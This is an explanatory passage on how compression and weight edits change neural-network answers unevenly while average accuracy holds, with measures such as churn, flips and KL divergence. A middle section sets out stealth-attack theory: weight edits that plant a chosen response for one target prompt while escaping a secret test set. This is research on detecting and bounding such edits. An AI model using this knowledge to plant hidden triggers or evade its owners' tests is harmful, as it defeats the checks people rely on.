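A less extreme version of this happened in the smaller Whisper models. Ginjala and colleagues divided the word error rate of the worst-served ethnic group by that of the best-served. Pruning half the weights reduced this ratio by 56% in the smallest model, where it damaged the best-served group more than the worst-served. The change rose steadily with model size, reaching a 58% increase in the largest model.

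A ratio and a difference can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. When the researchers rounded the second-smallest Whisper model to 4 bits, the word error rate rose from 9.6% to 12.3% for Canadian accents and from 24.9% to 27.8% for African accents. The ratio of the African rate to the Canadian rate fell from 2.6 to 2.3, which on its own would suggest progress towards equality, but the difference grew slightly, from 15.3 to 15.5 percentage points.

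Compression doesn't always reduce accuracy most on rare cases. Wu and colleagues tested compressed language models on PopQA, a set of factual questions sorted by how well known their subjects are. The models were still most accurate on famous facts, but they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure ones. For example, a fall from 50% to 40% on famous facts would lose a fifth of the original accuracy, while a fall from 20% to 18% on obscure facts would lose a tenth. Some of the few obscure questions a model gets right may also be easy to guess, and guesses could survive compression better than memorised details.

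Tran and colleagues also report a counterexample, in which heavier pruning narrowed the gap between groups. When a small network predicted ethnicity and they grouped people by age, the gap between the best and worst age groups was 17.9 points after pruning 30% of the weights and 13.4 after pruning 90%. Average accuracy hardly changed. The network was no longer predicting the group itself, so a common group did not benefit when the network guessed the most common answer. Training the pruned network to have equal losses across groups reduced the gap at 90% pruning further, to 5 points, but lowered average accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%.

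### Search results that change while accuracy holds

Compression can also affect one use of a network much more than another. In September 2026, Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues compared classification with retrieval in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*. A retrieval system ranks documents or images by how similar their feature vectors are to the query's. The image experiments used the same trained networks for both tasks, so the weights and their rounding errors were identical. Plain rounding to 4 bits hardly affected classification accuracy. The next table gives the share of answers that changed after this rounding.

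| Network | Classification | Top search result |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (images) | 6.2% | 45.5% |
| ViT-L/16 (images) | 2.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6 billion weights (text) | 4.3% | 33.4% |

The text model's classification figure comes from versions with further training. The figures were 8.6% and 41.2% when a single version was used for both tasks.

Rounding weights to 4 bits changed 14% to 46% of top search results across eight networks and six rounding methods. The lowest figures came from text models tested only on retrieval. For the three networks in the table, the range was 22.5% to 45.5%, so better rounding methods reduced the changes but did not eliminate them.

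A simple guarantee explains the difference between the tasks. Let $z_a$ be the score of the top result and $z_j$ the score of any rival. Quantization adds an error to each score, $\delta_a$ and $\delta_j$, and no error is larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The top result's new lead is

$$(z_a+\delta_a)-(z_j+\delta_j)=(z_a-z_j)+(\delta_a-\delta_j)\ge(z_a-z_j)-2\varepsilon.$$

If quantization changes each score by at most $\varepsilon$, the top score can fall by $\varepsilon$ while another rises by $\varepsilon$. The top result therefore stays first if it leads the runner-up by more than $2\varepsilon$. If the lead is smaller, errors of at most $\varepsilon$ could change the top result, but the errors that quantization actually causes may not. An error that shifts all the scores equally has no effect because it leaves the lead unchanged. In classification, the scores are logits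 and the lead is the decision margin.

At 4 bits, 85.8% of classification inputs had a lead above $2\varepsilon$, compared with 3.5% of search queries. Zhou and colleagues attribute this difference to training. A classifier learns to put the correct class ahead of every other class, whereas a retrieval model learns to put a relevant document ahead of a sample of other documents. Its training does not separate the best match from the second best.

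A changed result isn't always worse. On standard text collections, when quantization displaced a relevant top document, the replacement was irrelevant 66% of the time. When the larger of two CLIP models matched captions to photos, the share of captions whose correct photo ranked first fell only from 59.8% to 59.1%. But about 6.5% of all captions, or 10.9% of those originally matched correctly, were no longer matched correctly, and almost as many others became correct.

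The guarantee requires $\varepsilon$, which a user can measure only by running the original network too. Zhou and colleagues ran both networks on a set of unlabelled examples and used the errors to set a minimum lead. The compressed network's answer counts as safe if its lead is above this minimum, and the method allows at most 10% of inputs to pass despite a changed answer. In tests, 85.2% of ViT-B/16's classification inputs passed, and the answer had changed for 1.5% of those. Only 11.3% of text searches passed, and none of those results had changed. The 10% limit is an average over all inputs, so the changed answers that pass could still come mostly from one group.

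For classification, they also recovered 85–93% of the accuracy lost to 4-bit rounding by sending the quarter of inputs with the smallest leads to the original network. This would not work for retrieval, because nearly every query has a small lead. For retrieval, they instead gave more bits to the layers whose rounding most affected the top result's lead over the second. At an average of 3.5 bits per weight, rounding then changed 33.3% of top results, compared with 43.1% when they chose the layers by the usual measure of rounding error.

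## How averages and test sets miss concentrated damage

Several of the compressed networks above kept their average accuracy while one group lost several points. To see how, divide a test set into groups that don't overlap. Let $w_g$ be group $g$'s share of the test items and $\Delta_g$ the change in its accuracy. The net accuracy change is then

$$\Delta A=\sum_g w_g\,\Delta_g.$$

A large loss in one group can disappear from this sum because the group is small, because gains in other groups cancel the loss, or because the test set contains no examples from that group, so $w_g$ is zero.

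### Small groups

The face recognition system of Dumford and Scheirer covered 500 people, and their search accepted a loss of up to 1.5 points on inputs other than the impostor's. Suppose each person supplies the same number of test items and starts at the system's overall accuracy of 88.7%. If accuracy falls to zero for eight people and stays the same for everyone else, the average falls by

$$\frac{8}{500}\times 88.7=1.42\text{ points},$$

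which is within the limit. A ninth person would bring the fall to 1.60 points. More people could fail completely if the system was less accurate on them to begin with. At a starting accuracy of 50%, the limit has room for 14.

This calculation shows only what the 1.5-point limit allows, and the real losses may have been spread evenly. To rule out a complete failure for even one typical person, the limit would have to be below 0.18 points.

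### Gains that cancel losses

Corrections can hide new errors only if the network made errors before the change. A system with 88.7% accuracy has many errors to correct. In the extreme case, its accuracy could fall to zero for 56 of the 500 people without lowering the average, if it became perfect for the other 444.

A more accurate network has fewer old errors to correct, so corrections can offset fewer new errors. Suppose a face verification network gets 5,961 of 6,000 pairs right before a weight change and 5,959 after it. The change caused at least two new errors and at most 41, the number if it also corrected all 39 old errors.

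The groups in the formula can also be types of question. If half the 6,000 pairs are matched, a weight change could make the network wrong on ten more matched pairs and right on eight more mismatched ones. Accuracy would fall by only 0.03 points, but the false non-match rate would rise by 0.33 points.

### What 6,000 pairs can measure

When Zehavi and colleagues scattered one person's images, benign accuracy on LFW fell from 99.35% to 99.32%, or by about two of the test's 6,000 pairs. If the pairs were independent random draws, the standard error of a single score of 99.35% would be

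$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9935\times0.0065}{6000}}\approx0.0010,$$

or 0.10 points, which is about six pairs. A different random set of 6,000 pairs could therefore easily change the score by more than 0.03 points. The true uncertainty may be larger, because some pairs share a person.

The measured fall may still be more than noise, because the original and edited networks were tested on the same pairs, and a paired test can detect much smaller differences than a comparison of two separate scores. But averaging over 100 edits doesn't make the test set any larger, because every edited network was tested on the same 6,000 pairs.

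Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2007), who introduced the dataset in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, ask researchers to publish a standard error with every score. They calculate it from the spread of accuracy across the test's ten parts and warn that it may be slightly too low, because the thresholds for different parts are set using overlapping data. Zehavi and colleagues don't include standard errors in their accuracy tables.

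Wrong labels also matter at this scale. The dataset's website, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, lists seven test pairs that are labeled as matches but show two different people. A perfect system would be marked wrong on all seven and score 99.88%. A weight change that made a network wrongly accept one of these pairs as a match would raise its score.

### Who is missing from the test

LFW contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people, but 4,069 of those people (71%) have only one image. They can never appear in a matched pair, so the test can't measure whether a system still recognises them. An edit that scatters one person's images makes the system fail to recognise that person, and it could do the same to someone it wasn't meant to affect.

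The 3,000 matched pairs come from the other 1,680 people, an average of 1.8 pairs each. If a weight change made the system fail on both matched pairs of a person who has two, accuracy would fall by 0.03 percentage points, as much as the entire drop Zehavi and colleagues measured.

Huang and colleagues made each mismatched pair by picking two people at random and then one image of each. The 3,000 mismatched pairs have 6,000 places for 5,749 people, so each person appears about once on average, but we can expect about 35% not to appear in any. People with a single image can't be in matched pairs either, so about 1,400 of them would be missing from the test entirely.

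The test covers a far smaller share of the possible pairs of people, at most 3,000 of the 16.5 million in the dataset. If a weight change made the system confuse two particular bystanders, the test would almost certainly miss it. Random pairing also produces few of the look-alike pairs that make SLLFW a harder test.

Some groups are missing from the dataset or rare in it. According to the website, LFW has no babies, very few children, very few people over 80, relatively few women, and little or no representation of many ethnicities. The website also warns that the dataset is too small to support strong statistical conclusions about subgroups or to show that software has been thoroughly tested.

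### The chance of testing no affected input

Suppose a weight change alters the answers to a share $q$ of all inputs. If a tester draws $n$ inputs independently at random, the chance that none of them is affected is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

For a test of 6,000 inputs, this gives:

| Share of inputs affected | Chance that the test includes none |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 55% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 94% |
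| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.4% |

A test of this size would therefore probably miss a change that affects 1 input in 10,000. The tester would need about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected input.

As with the random chips earlier, we can also work backwards from a test that found nothing. If no answer changed, setting $(1-q)^n$ to 0.05 and solving for $q$ gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of about

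$$q\le\frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 6,000 answers changed, up to 1 in 2,000 of all answers could still have changed. For a system that makes a million decisions a day, that is up to 500 a day. The limit for a small group is much weaker. If a group has 20 test items and none of their answers changed, up to 14% of that group's answers could have changed. (The exact formula gives 14%, and the approximation $3/n$ gives 15%.)

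These limits require comparing individual answers before and after the change, not just overall accuracy. The test inputs also have to come from the same population as the inputs the system will receive in use.

A test set can have far fewer independent items than images. Suppose a weight change affects either all of a person's images or none of them, and the test has 60 images of each of 100 people. If the change affects 1% of people, the chance that the test includes none of them is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. With 6,000 images of 6,000 different people, that chance would be practically zero. If no answer changed in the test of 100 people, the change could still affect up to about 3% of people, at 95% confidence.

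### Changes that leave a secret test set untouched

An attacker has a reason to make $q$ as small as possible. In *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) studied how likely such a change is to escape a test the attacker has never seen. The network's owner keeps a secret set of at most $n$ inputs and checks that the network's outputs on them stay the same. The attack succeeds if it changes the output for one target input by a chosen amount and changes no output on the secret set by more than a small tolerance, which can be zero.

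The edits to FaceNet shifted every input whose feature vector overlapped with the removed direction. Tyukin and colleagues instead add one unit that outputs zero unless an input's feature vector extends past a threshold in the target's direction. Inputs below the threshold keep exactly the same output, so the added unit can change results on the secret set only if some input in that set is above the threshold.

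Their first theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The feature vectors of the secret inputs all lie within a known distance $R$ of a central point.
- The attacker can pick a random direction in feature space and find an input whose feature vector lies close to a chosen point in that direction. This input becomes the target.

Let $d$ be the number of dimensions of the feature space. Let $c$ be the lowest cosine with the target's direction at which a secret input could activate the unit. If the attacker can hit the chosen point exactly, the chance of success is at least

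$$1-n\,\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{2\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\bigl((d+1)/2\bigr)}\cdot\frac{(1-c^2)^{(d-1)/2}}{c},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The proof treats directions as points on a sphere. Each secret input rules out a cap of directions around its own, because a target in that cap might share its activation with the input. The expression multiplied by $n$ is an upper limit on the cap's share of the sphere, and adding up $n$ caps limits the total chance of failure. The power $(d-1)/2$ makes each cap's share shrink exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

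With 6,000 secret inputs and $c=0.3$, the formula gives no guarantee in 100 dimensions, but it guarantees a success rate of at least 95% in 200 dimensions and above 99.9% in 300. A larger $c$ also helps the attacker. A second theorem gives the same guarantee when the target must lie near a chosen input in feature space.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the attacker can't hit the chosen point exactly. A third theorem is less sensitive to such errors, but it assumes that the secret inputs are random draws whose feature vectors don't bunch together. In many dimensions, such vectors point in widely different directions, so few come near any one target. Tyukin and colleagues compared the two guarantees for 2,500 secret inputs and 200 dimensions. The table gives the attacker's error as a share of the chosen point's distance from the centre.

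| Attacker's error | Guaranteed success, any secret set | Guaranteed success, random and well-spread set |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 99.0% |
| 10% | none | 88.6% |
| 15% | none | 53.3% |
| 20% | none | 14.8% |
| 30% | none | 0.04% |

"None" means the formula gives a negative number or doesn't apply. The attack may still work in those cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Enlarging a random, well-spread test set helps the owner little unless its size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

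Real networks may use far fewer dimensions than they have features. Tyukin and colleagues tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 128 features, of which only about nine were above zero for a typical image. In 13 of 20 attempts, the added unit did not activate on any of the 1,000 secret images. In the other seven, at least one image activated it. Counting those seven as failures is strict, since a small activation may not change the network's answer.

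On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded in all 20 attempts when the researchers added a unit and in 17 of 20 when they replaced an existing one. (By the calculation above, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.) When they restricted the attack to fewer dimensions, the successes fell to 10 and 8. Doubling the distance between the target's feature vector and the reference point restored them to 20 and 17. Both results agree with the formula, because fewer dimensions reduce $d$ and a greater distance increases $c$.

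Replacing a unit has a side effect, because the network loses whatever the old unit did. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, 85 of the 128 units in the edited layer could each be removed alone without changing any answers on the secret images. Removing any one of the other 43 changed fewer than 3% of answers, and usually fewer than 1%.

The theorems cover only damage to a single constructed input, whereas the face edits aimed to affect every ordinary photo of a person. The experiments also treated pixel values as continuous, but ordinary image files round them, which could make it harder to reproduce the chosen input exactly. The attack fails if the secret set includes inputs very close to the target. The guarantee applies only to tests of a network's outputs, so comparing the stored weights with a trusted copy would still reveal the change.

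### Extending the theory to language models

In a language model, the target is a prompt, which an attacker can't adjust continuously to reach a chosen point in feature space. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues therefore developed a different theory in *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024). Their edits replace one unit in the model with a detector for the target prompt and produce a chosen response when the detector activates. This could let a developer correct a single wrong answer or an attacker insert one.

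The detector compares feature vectors that the model has scaled to length 1. In its simplest form, it activates if the cosine between a prompt's vector and the target's is above $1-\theta$. The experiments used $\theta=0.005$, so the vectors must be within about 5.7 degrees of each other.

We can limit the share $q$ of prompts that activate the detector without knowing where the target lies. Draw two prompts at random. The chance that both activate the detector is $q^2$. If they do, each is within 5.7 degrees of the target, so they are within 11.5 degrees of each other. Let $P$ be the chance that two random prompts are that close. Then $q^2$ can't be larger than $P$, which gives

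$$q\le\sqrt{P}.$$

Sutton and colleagues express this result through the intrinsic dimension of the feature vectors, which measures how widely they spread:

$$d_{\text{int}}=-1-\log_2P,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\le2^{-(1+d_{\text{int}})/2}.$$

In their general definition, $x$ and $y are two feature vectors drawn at random, and $P$ is the probability that $(x-y)\cdot y$ is at least some threshold. The intrinsic dimension is exactly $d$ when the points are spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball and the threshold is zero. The detector's threshold is $2\theta(\theta-2)$, which corresponds to the 11.5 degrees above.

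Combining this limit with $(1-q)^n$ shows how intrinsic dimension affects a test of 6,000 random prompts:

| Intrinsic dimension | Largest share of prompts affected | Chance that the test includes none |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 in 1,024 | at least 0.3% |
| 29 | 1 in 32,768 | at least 83% |
| 39 | 1 in 1,048,576 | at least 99.4% |

This result assumes a fixed target and random test prompts. A second theorem covers a fixed test prompt and a random target, such as a prompt with random typing errors or a random sentence before it. The same formula gives an upper limit on the chance that the test prompt activates the detector, but it uses the intrinsic dimension of the possible targets. An attacker who chooses how to vary the target can therefore estimate the risk of discovery without seeing the owner's test.

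Intrinsic dimension is usually much lower than the number of features, so a wide layer doesn't guarantee a selective edit. Sutton and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension was low in early layers and highest about halfway through Llama 3, GPT-J and Mamba, which has a different architecture from the other two. Edits were also less selective in early layers. In middle and later layers, virtually no other prompt in the same dataset activated the detector.

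Sample size limits how small a $q$ this method can establish. Sutton and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, which form about 200 million pairs. The smallest nonzero estimate of $P$ is therefore 1 in 200 million, which gives an upper bound on $q$ of about 1 in 14,000. Running the detector on all 20,000 prompts and finding no activations would give an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700. The theorem's main advantage is that one estimate applies to every possible target, so each edit doesn't need its own test.

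The limit also holds only for the kind of prompts used to estimate it. Two random Wikipedia passages rarely have nearly identical feature vectors, but two questions that differ only in the names they mention might. If a model's users mostly ask questions that resemble the target, the detector could activate far more often than the limit estimated from Wikipedia.

A detector that never activates on other prompts can still change a model slightly, because it has replaced a working unit. Sutton and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. They found some increase in perplexity when they ran the edited models on the original models' responses to other prompts. The increase came from the edit itself in early layers and from the loss of the old unit in later layers.

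## Measures of the difference between the original and changed model

To count the answers that a weight perturbation changes, a tester runs the original and changed networks on the same items and compares their answers to each item.

### New errors, repaired errors and churn

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the original network gets 800 right. A weight change makes 90 of those answers wrong and corrects 85 of the other 200.

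| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 710 | 90 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 85 | 115 | 200 |
| Total | 795 | 205 | 1,000 |

Write $b$ for the number of new errors, $r$ for the number of repaired errors and $N$ for the number of items. Then

$$\text{net accuracy change}=\frac{r-b}{N}=-0.5\text{ points},\qquad \text{churn}=\frac{r+b}{N}=17.5\%.$$

Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, but more than one item in six changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. New errors make up 9% of all items and 11.25% of the items that the network originally got right. Both percentages are useful, so a report should state which denominator it uses. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which deals with replacing an old model with a new one, calls new errors negative flips and divides their number by the total number of items.

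Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, link the two quantities through the share of changes that are repairs, $f=r/(r+b)$:

$$\text{net accuracy change}=\text{churn}\times(2f-1).$$

In the example, $f$ is 0.486, so nearly all of the churn cancels out. If $f$ is exactly one half, accuracy doesn't change, however high the churn is.

Churn cannot be estimated well from the two accuracies alone. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of one classifier with 90% accuracy and another with 91%. Churn between them is 1% if the second is right wherever the first is, and 19% if they never err on the same item.

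### When one wrong answer replaces another

Churn leaves out items that the network gets wrong both times, even if the wrong answer changes. The decision change rate counts every item whose answer changes, including switches from one wrong answer to another. If 40 of the 115 items in the bottom row switched this way, the decision change rate would be (90 + 85 + 40)/1,000, or 21.5%.

A tester can compute the decision change rate without knowing the correct answers, so any inputs will do, including a large sample of real use. The top-1 overlap used to test edited language models is 100% minus the decision change rate for the first token of the reply. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that the decision change rate, like churn, can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, because at least one model must be wrong whenever their answers differ.

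The decision change rate and churn differed widely in *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026), which compressed Laya, a model with 421 million weights that picks one of several named options. The compressed model was tested on 800 public benchmark questions unlike Laya's training data. Rounding most of the weights to 4 bits changed 171 decisions, of which 52 were new errors, 48 were repairs and 71 replaced one wrong answer with another. The decision change rate was therefore 21.4%, churn was 12.5% and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Wrong-to-wrong changes were common because the original model got only 37% of these questions right.

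The names of these measures vary. Cormier and colleagues use "churn" for the decision change rate, which includes any changed prediction. "Flips" can mean either the decision change rate or the rate of changes in correctness, depending on the author. The two rates are equal when there are only two possible answers, because every changed answer then also changes correctness.

### Flips in compressed language models

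Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the use of "flips" for compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Their flips are churn as defined here. They credit earlier work on the language model BERT with a related measure, label loyalty.

In tests of six quantization schemes on Llama 2 and Yi chat models across seven tasks, accuracy differed from the original by 0–2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Only one scheme, which rounded the weights to 8 bits and left the activations at 16, produced a negligible number of flips. On the multiple-choice tasks, also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the totals by 19% to 43%.

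The number of corrected answers nearly equals the number of new errors, which is surprising at first. Most of the original model's answers are right, so more answers can become wrong than can become right. Also, on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer that changes at random has only a one in three chance of becoming right.

Dutta and colleagues explain the rough balance between new errors and corrected answers by the model's smaller margins on questions it gets wrong. On MMLU, the largest Llama 2 model's top option led in probability by 0.76 on average when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One form of 4-bit rounding then changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. For a model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, these rates would mean 30 new errors and 53 changed wrong answers. If a third of those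 53 became right, the model would gain 18 correct answers, and accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points even though 83 answers had changed. The share that becomes right can exceed a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

It is less certain whether flips matter to users. GPT-4 gave the models' replies in two-turn conversations a score out of 10. The largest Llama 2 model scored 7.43 before compression and 6.80 to 7.23 after. But three of the six compressed versions of the 13-billion-weight model scored higher than the original, by up to 0.35 points. Dutta and colleagues attribute these gains to noise in GPT-4's scoring, and the same noise could account for some of the losses. They describe flips as a warning that the model's behaviour has changed in a way that may or may not make its results visibly worse.

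### Changes in probability before an answer changes

All the measures so far stay at zero until a top answer changes, but a perturbation can bring many answers close to changing without changing any. To detect this, we can compare the probabilities that the two models give to each answer.

Let $p$ be the original model's probabilities and $q$ the changed model's. The two usual measures are

$$\text{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|,\qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

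Total variation (TV) is the share of probability that has to move between answers to turn the original model's distribution $p$ into the changed model's distribution $q$. KL divergence is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over answers drawn from the original model. Both are zero when the distributions are identical. Total variation can't exceed 1, while KL divergence has no upper limit.

| Answer | Before | After | Contribution to TV | Contribution to KL |
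|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.1116 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.025 | −0.0462 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.025 | −0.0446 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.021 |

The top answer is still A, so this input doesn't count toward churn or the decision change rate. But the decision margin, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, has fallen from 0.51 to 0.13, so a second perturbation of the same kind could easily change the answer.

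A small enough total variation also guarantees that the most probable answer stays the same. No answer's probability can change by more than the total variation, so the gap between two answers' probabilities can shrink by at most twice that amount. In the table the gap was 0.20, so no change with a total variation below 0.10 could have altered the answer. A total variation of exactly 0.10 would have produced a tie if all the probability that A lost had gone to B.

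KL divergence is more sensitive than total variation to an answer becoming extremely improbable. Suppose an answer's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, and the only other answer, which starts at 0.99, gains the difference. Total variation is 0.01, a tenth of its value in the table, while KL divergence is 0.082, four times its value in the table. This sensitivity helps a tester who cares about rare answers, but the most probable answer in this example stays the same.

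A model's probabilities can shift a lot with little effect on its performance at a task. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) rounded Teuken, a 7-billion-weight model, to 4 bits and tested it on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics. Accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7% and churn was 4.84%, but total variation was 0.56. They measured total variation over every token that could come next after the question, whereas accuracy depends only on which of the offered answers the model prefers. Much of the probability may have moved between tokens that did not affect that choice. They also prove that grouping tokens into answers cannot increase total variation.

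Neither measure uses the correct answers, so neither shows whether a change improved or damaged the model. Nikolić and colleagues tested KL divergence on 28 quantized versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a programming model. Across all versions, those with higher KL divergence tended to have lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant.

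They chose the cutoff for "closest" so that the correlation would not be significant, which makes this result partly circular. However, they found similar correlations (−0.07 and −0.23) among versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score. Narrowing the range of models weakens most correlations, but among the closest versions KL still correlated with the number of items whose correctness changed (0.94 and 0.55). KL is therefore useful for identifying badly damaged models, but it is a poor way to choose between good ones.

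### How many decisions a divergence implies

Reports on compressed models often give a KL divergence but no decision change rate. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked out how to convert one into the other. She made 802 altered copies of 19 language models by rounding or pruning the weights, adding Gaussian noise to them, or removing layers. One further method rounded stored intermediate values instead of weights. Each copy and its original predicted every next token of the same fixed text, so a changed prediction could not affect later ones.

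The decision change rate was close to the average total variation. The ratio between them had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A total variation of 0.04 therefore means that roughly 4% of next-token choices changed.

KL divergence follows a different rule, in which decision changes grow approximately as its square root. Suppose only two answers compete, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and a perturbation shifts the margin by a small amount $d$. Then

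$$\text{TV}\approx p(1-p)\,|d|,\qquad \text{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

KL has no term proportional to $d$ because it is at its minimum, zero, when nothing changes. With $p=0.6$, a shift of 0.1 gives a total variation of 0.024 and a KL of 0.0012. A shift of 0.2 doubles the total variation and quadruples the KL. If small margins are evenly spread, it also about doubles the number of inputs whose decisions could change. The number of decision changes therefore grows in proportion to $d$, and so to the square root of KL.

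The same simplified case explains why the ratio to total variation is close to 1. Let $\rho$ be the share of inputs per unit of margin, the same at every margin $g$ that matters. Half of all shifts go towards the rival, so a share $\rho|d|/2$ of the answers changes. The leading answer's probability is $\sigma(g)=1/(1+e^{-g})$, and the average total variation is

$$\rho|d|\int_0^\infty\sigma(g)\bigl(1-\sigma(g)\bigr)\,dg=\frac{\rho|d|}{2},$$

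because the expression inside the integral is the derivative of $\sigma$, which rises from ½ to 1. Real models depart from this case in two ways. Large margins are rarer than small ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens other than the top two also gain or lose probability, which lowers it. In Felicio's data the two effects largely cancel.

Decision changes scale roughly with the square root of KL, so a reported drop in KL usually comes with a proportionally smaller drop in decision changes. Gemma 3 models that Google trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding had 29–57% of the KL of ordinary models rounded in the same way, but 55–77% as many decision changes. That range is close to the square roots of 0.29 and 0.57, which are 0.54 and 0.75.

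KL figures from different texts are hard to compare because the number of decision changes is roughly proportional to the average square root of each token's KL, not to the average KL. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in another a quarter of the tokens have a KL of 0.04 and the rest have zero. Both texts average 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 in the first and 0.05 in the second, so the second has about half as many decision changes. Solutions to mathematics problems resemble the second text because most of their tokens are nearly certain. Total variation avoids the problem because it is proportional to the shift in the model's predictions at every token.

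Felicio compared pairs of copies whose decision change rates differed by at least 10%, and counted how often each measure was lower for the copy with the higher rate.

| Copies compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is a good guide to how many decisions changed when the model and text are the same. In a comparison of two separate reports, the one with the higher KL has fewer changed decisions about one time in nine.

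The square-root rule holds up to an average KL of about 0.25, above which decisions change faster than it predicts. The ratio near 1 was observed in language models, and no theorem guarantees it. In Felicio's follow-up tests, one model had a ratio of 0.91 on computer code. Khan and Tiwari found much larger departures from 1 in Laya. On questions like those in its training data, the ratio was 0.92 for rounding but 0.07 for deleting layers. Deletion made the probabilities much more even without changing which option came first. On the unfamiliar benchmark questions, where margins were small, the ratio for rounding was 1.83.

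### Gaussian noise compared with compression

If compression acts like random noise, experiments with Gaussian noise can predict how many decisions compression will change. Felicio tested this by leaving out one kind of perturbation at a time, fitting a curve of decision changes against KL to the rest for each model and text, and comparing the omitted kind with that curve.

| Perturbation | Decision changes relative to the curve |
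|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in the weights | 0.995 |
| Simple rounding | 1.022 |
| Rounding with GPTQ | 0.996 |
| Rounding with AWQ | 1.003 |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 0.990 |
| Pruning with SparseGPT | 1.024 |
| Pruning with Wanda | 1.007 |
| Removing layers | 0.945 |

At the same KL, on the same model and text, Gaussian noise changes almost exactly as many decisions as standard compression. Near the point where an answer changes, compression lowers margins about as often as it raises them. Compression therefore behaves like a typical random change of its size rather than a worst-case one.

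The match was weaker on a collection of code that Felicio had held out, where the typical deviation from the KL curve was 7.5% and the largest was 43%. With total variation instead of KL, the typical deviation was 2.7%, but she made that comparison only after seeing the results.

Two perturbations that change the same number of decisions can affect accuracy very differently. Felicio pruned a 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model in two ways that gave the same KL and nearly the same decision change rate on mathematics problems. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while pruning with Wanda raised it by 4.8. Gaussian noise can stand in for compression when estimating how many next-token choices will change, but testers have to check the final answers to find out whether they get worse.

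### Measures of concentration

To see who bears the losses, a tester has to compute the measures separately for each class, person or group. Four summaries are useful:

- the change in accuracy for each group
- the largest loss in any group
- worst-group accuracy after the perturbation
- a low percentile across groups, such as the accuracy that only the worst-served 5% of people fall below

Suppose the 1,000 items at the start of this section come from 50 people, with 20 items each, and the original network gets 16 right for each person. The 90 new errors and 85 repairs could be spread almost evenly across the 50 people. Or the changed network could get every item wrong for five people, which accounts for 80 of the new errors, and make all its repairs among the other 45.

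| Measure | Spread evenly | Concentrated on five people |
|---|---|---|
| Net accuracy change | −0.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Churn | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Median change per person | 0 | +10 points |
| Largest loss for one person | 5 points | 80 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 75% | 0% |
| 5th percentile of accuracy | 75% | 0% |

Worst-group accuracy can miss a large loss in a group whose accuracy started well above the others', as with the older men in CelebA. With 50 people, the 5th percentile excludes the two with the lowest accuracy, so it would miss a perturbation that ruined accuracy for only one person.

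The largest loss catches both cases, but it overstates the damage when groups are small. If the 90 new errors and 85 repairs in the example fell on items at random, we would expect about one of the 50 people to lose at least 20 points. A largest loss of 20 points would therefore not be evidence of concentrated damage, though a loss of 80 points would be. Testing more items per person would make smaller losses detectable.

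When few correct answers are available, the decision change rate per group can help a tester choose which groups to check. Khan and Tiwari found that 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of Laya's decisions on familiar kinds of question and 21.4% on the unfamiliar benchmarks. They also sorted questions by the original model's confidence. Averaged over six compression methods, decisions changed on 23.4% of questions in the least confident fifth and 2.6% in the most confident fifth. Measuring confidence doesn't require correct answers either, so a tester can use it to choose which inputs to check by hand, though checking only low-confidence inputs would miss groups on which the original model was confident.

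### What each measure needs, detects and misses

Every measure below except worst-group accuracy and the low percentile requires results from both the original and the changed network.

| Measure | Also needs | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
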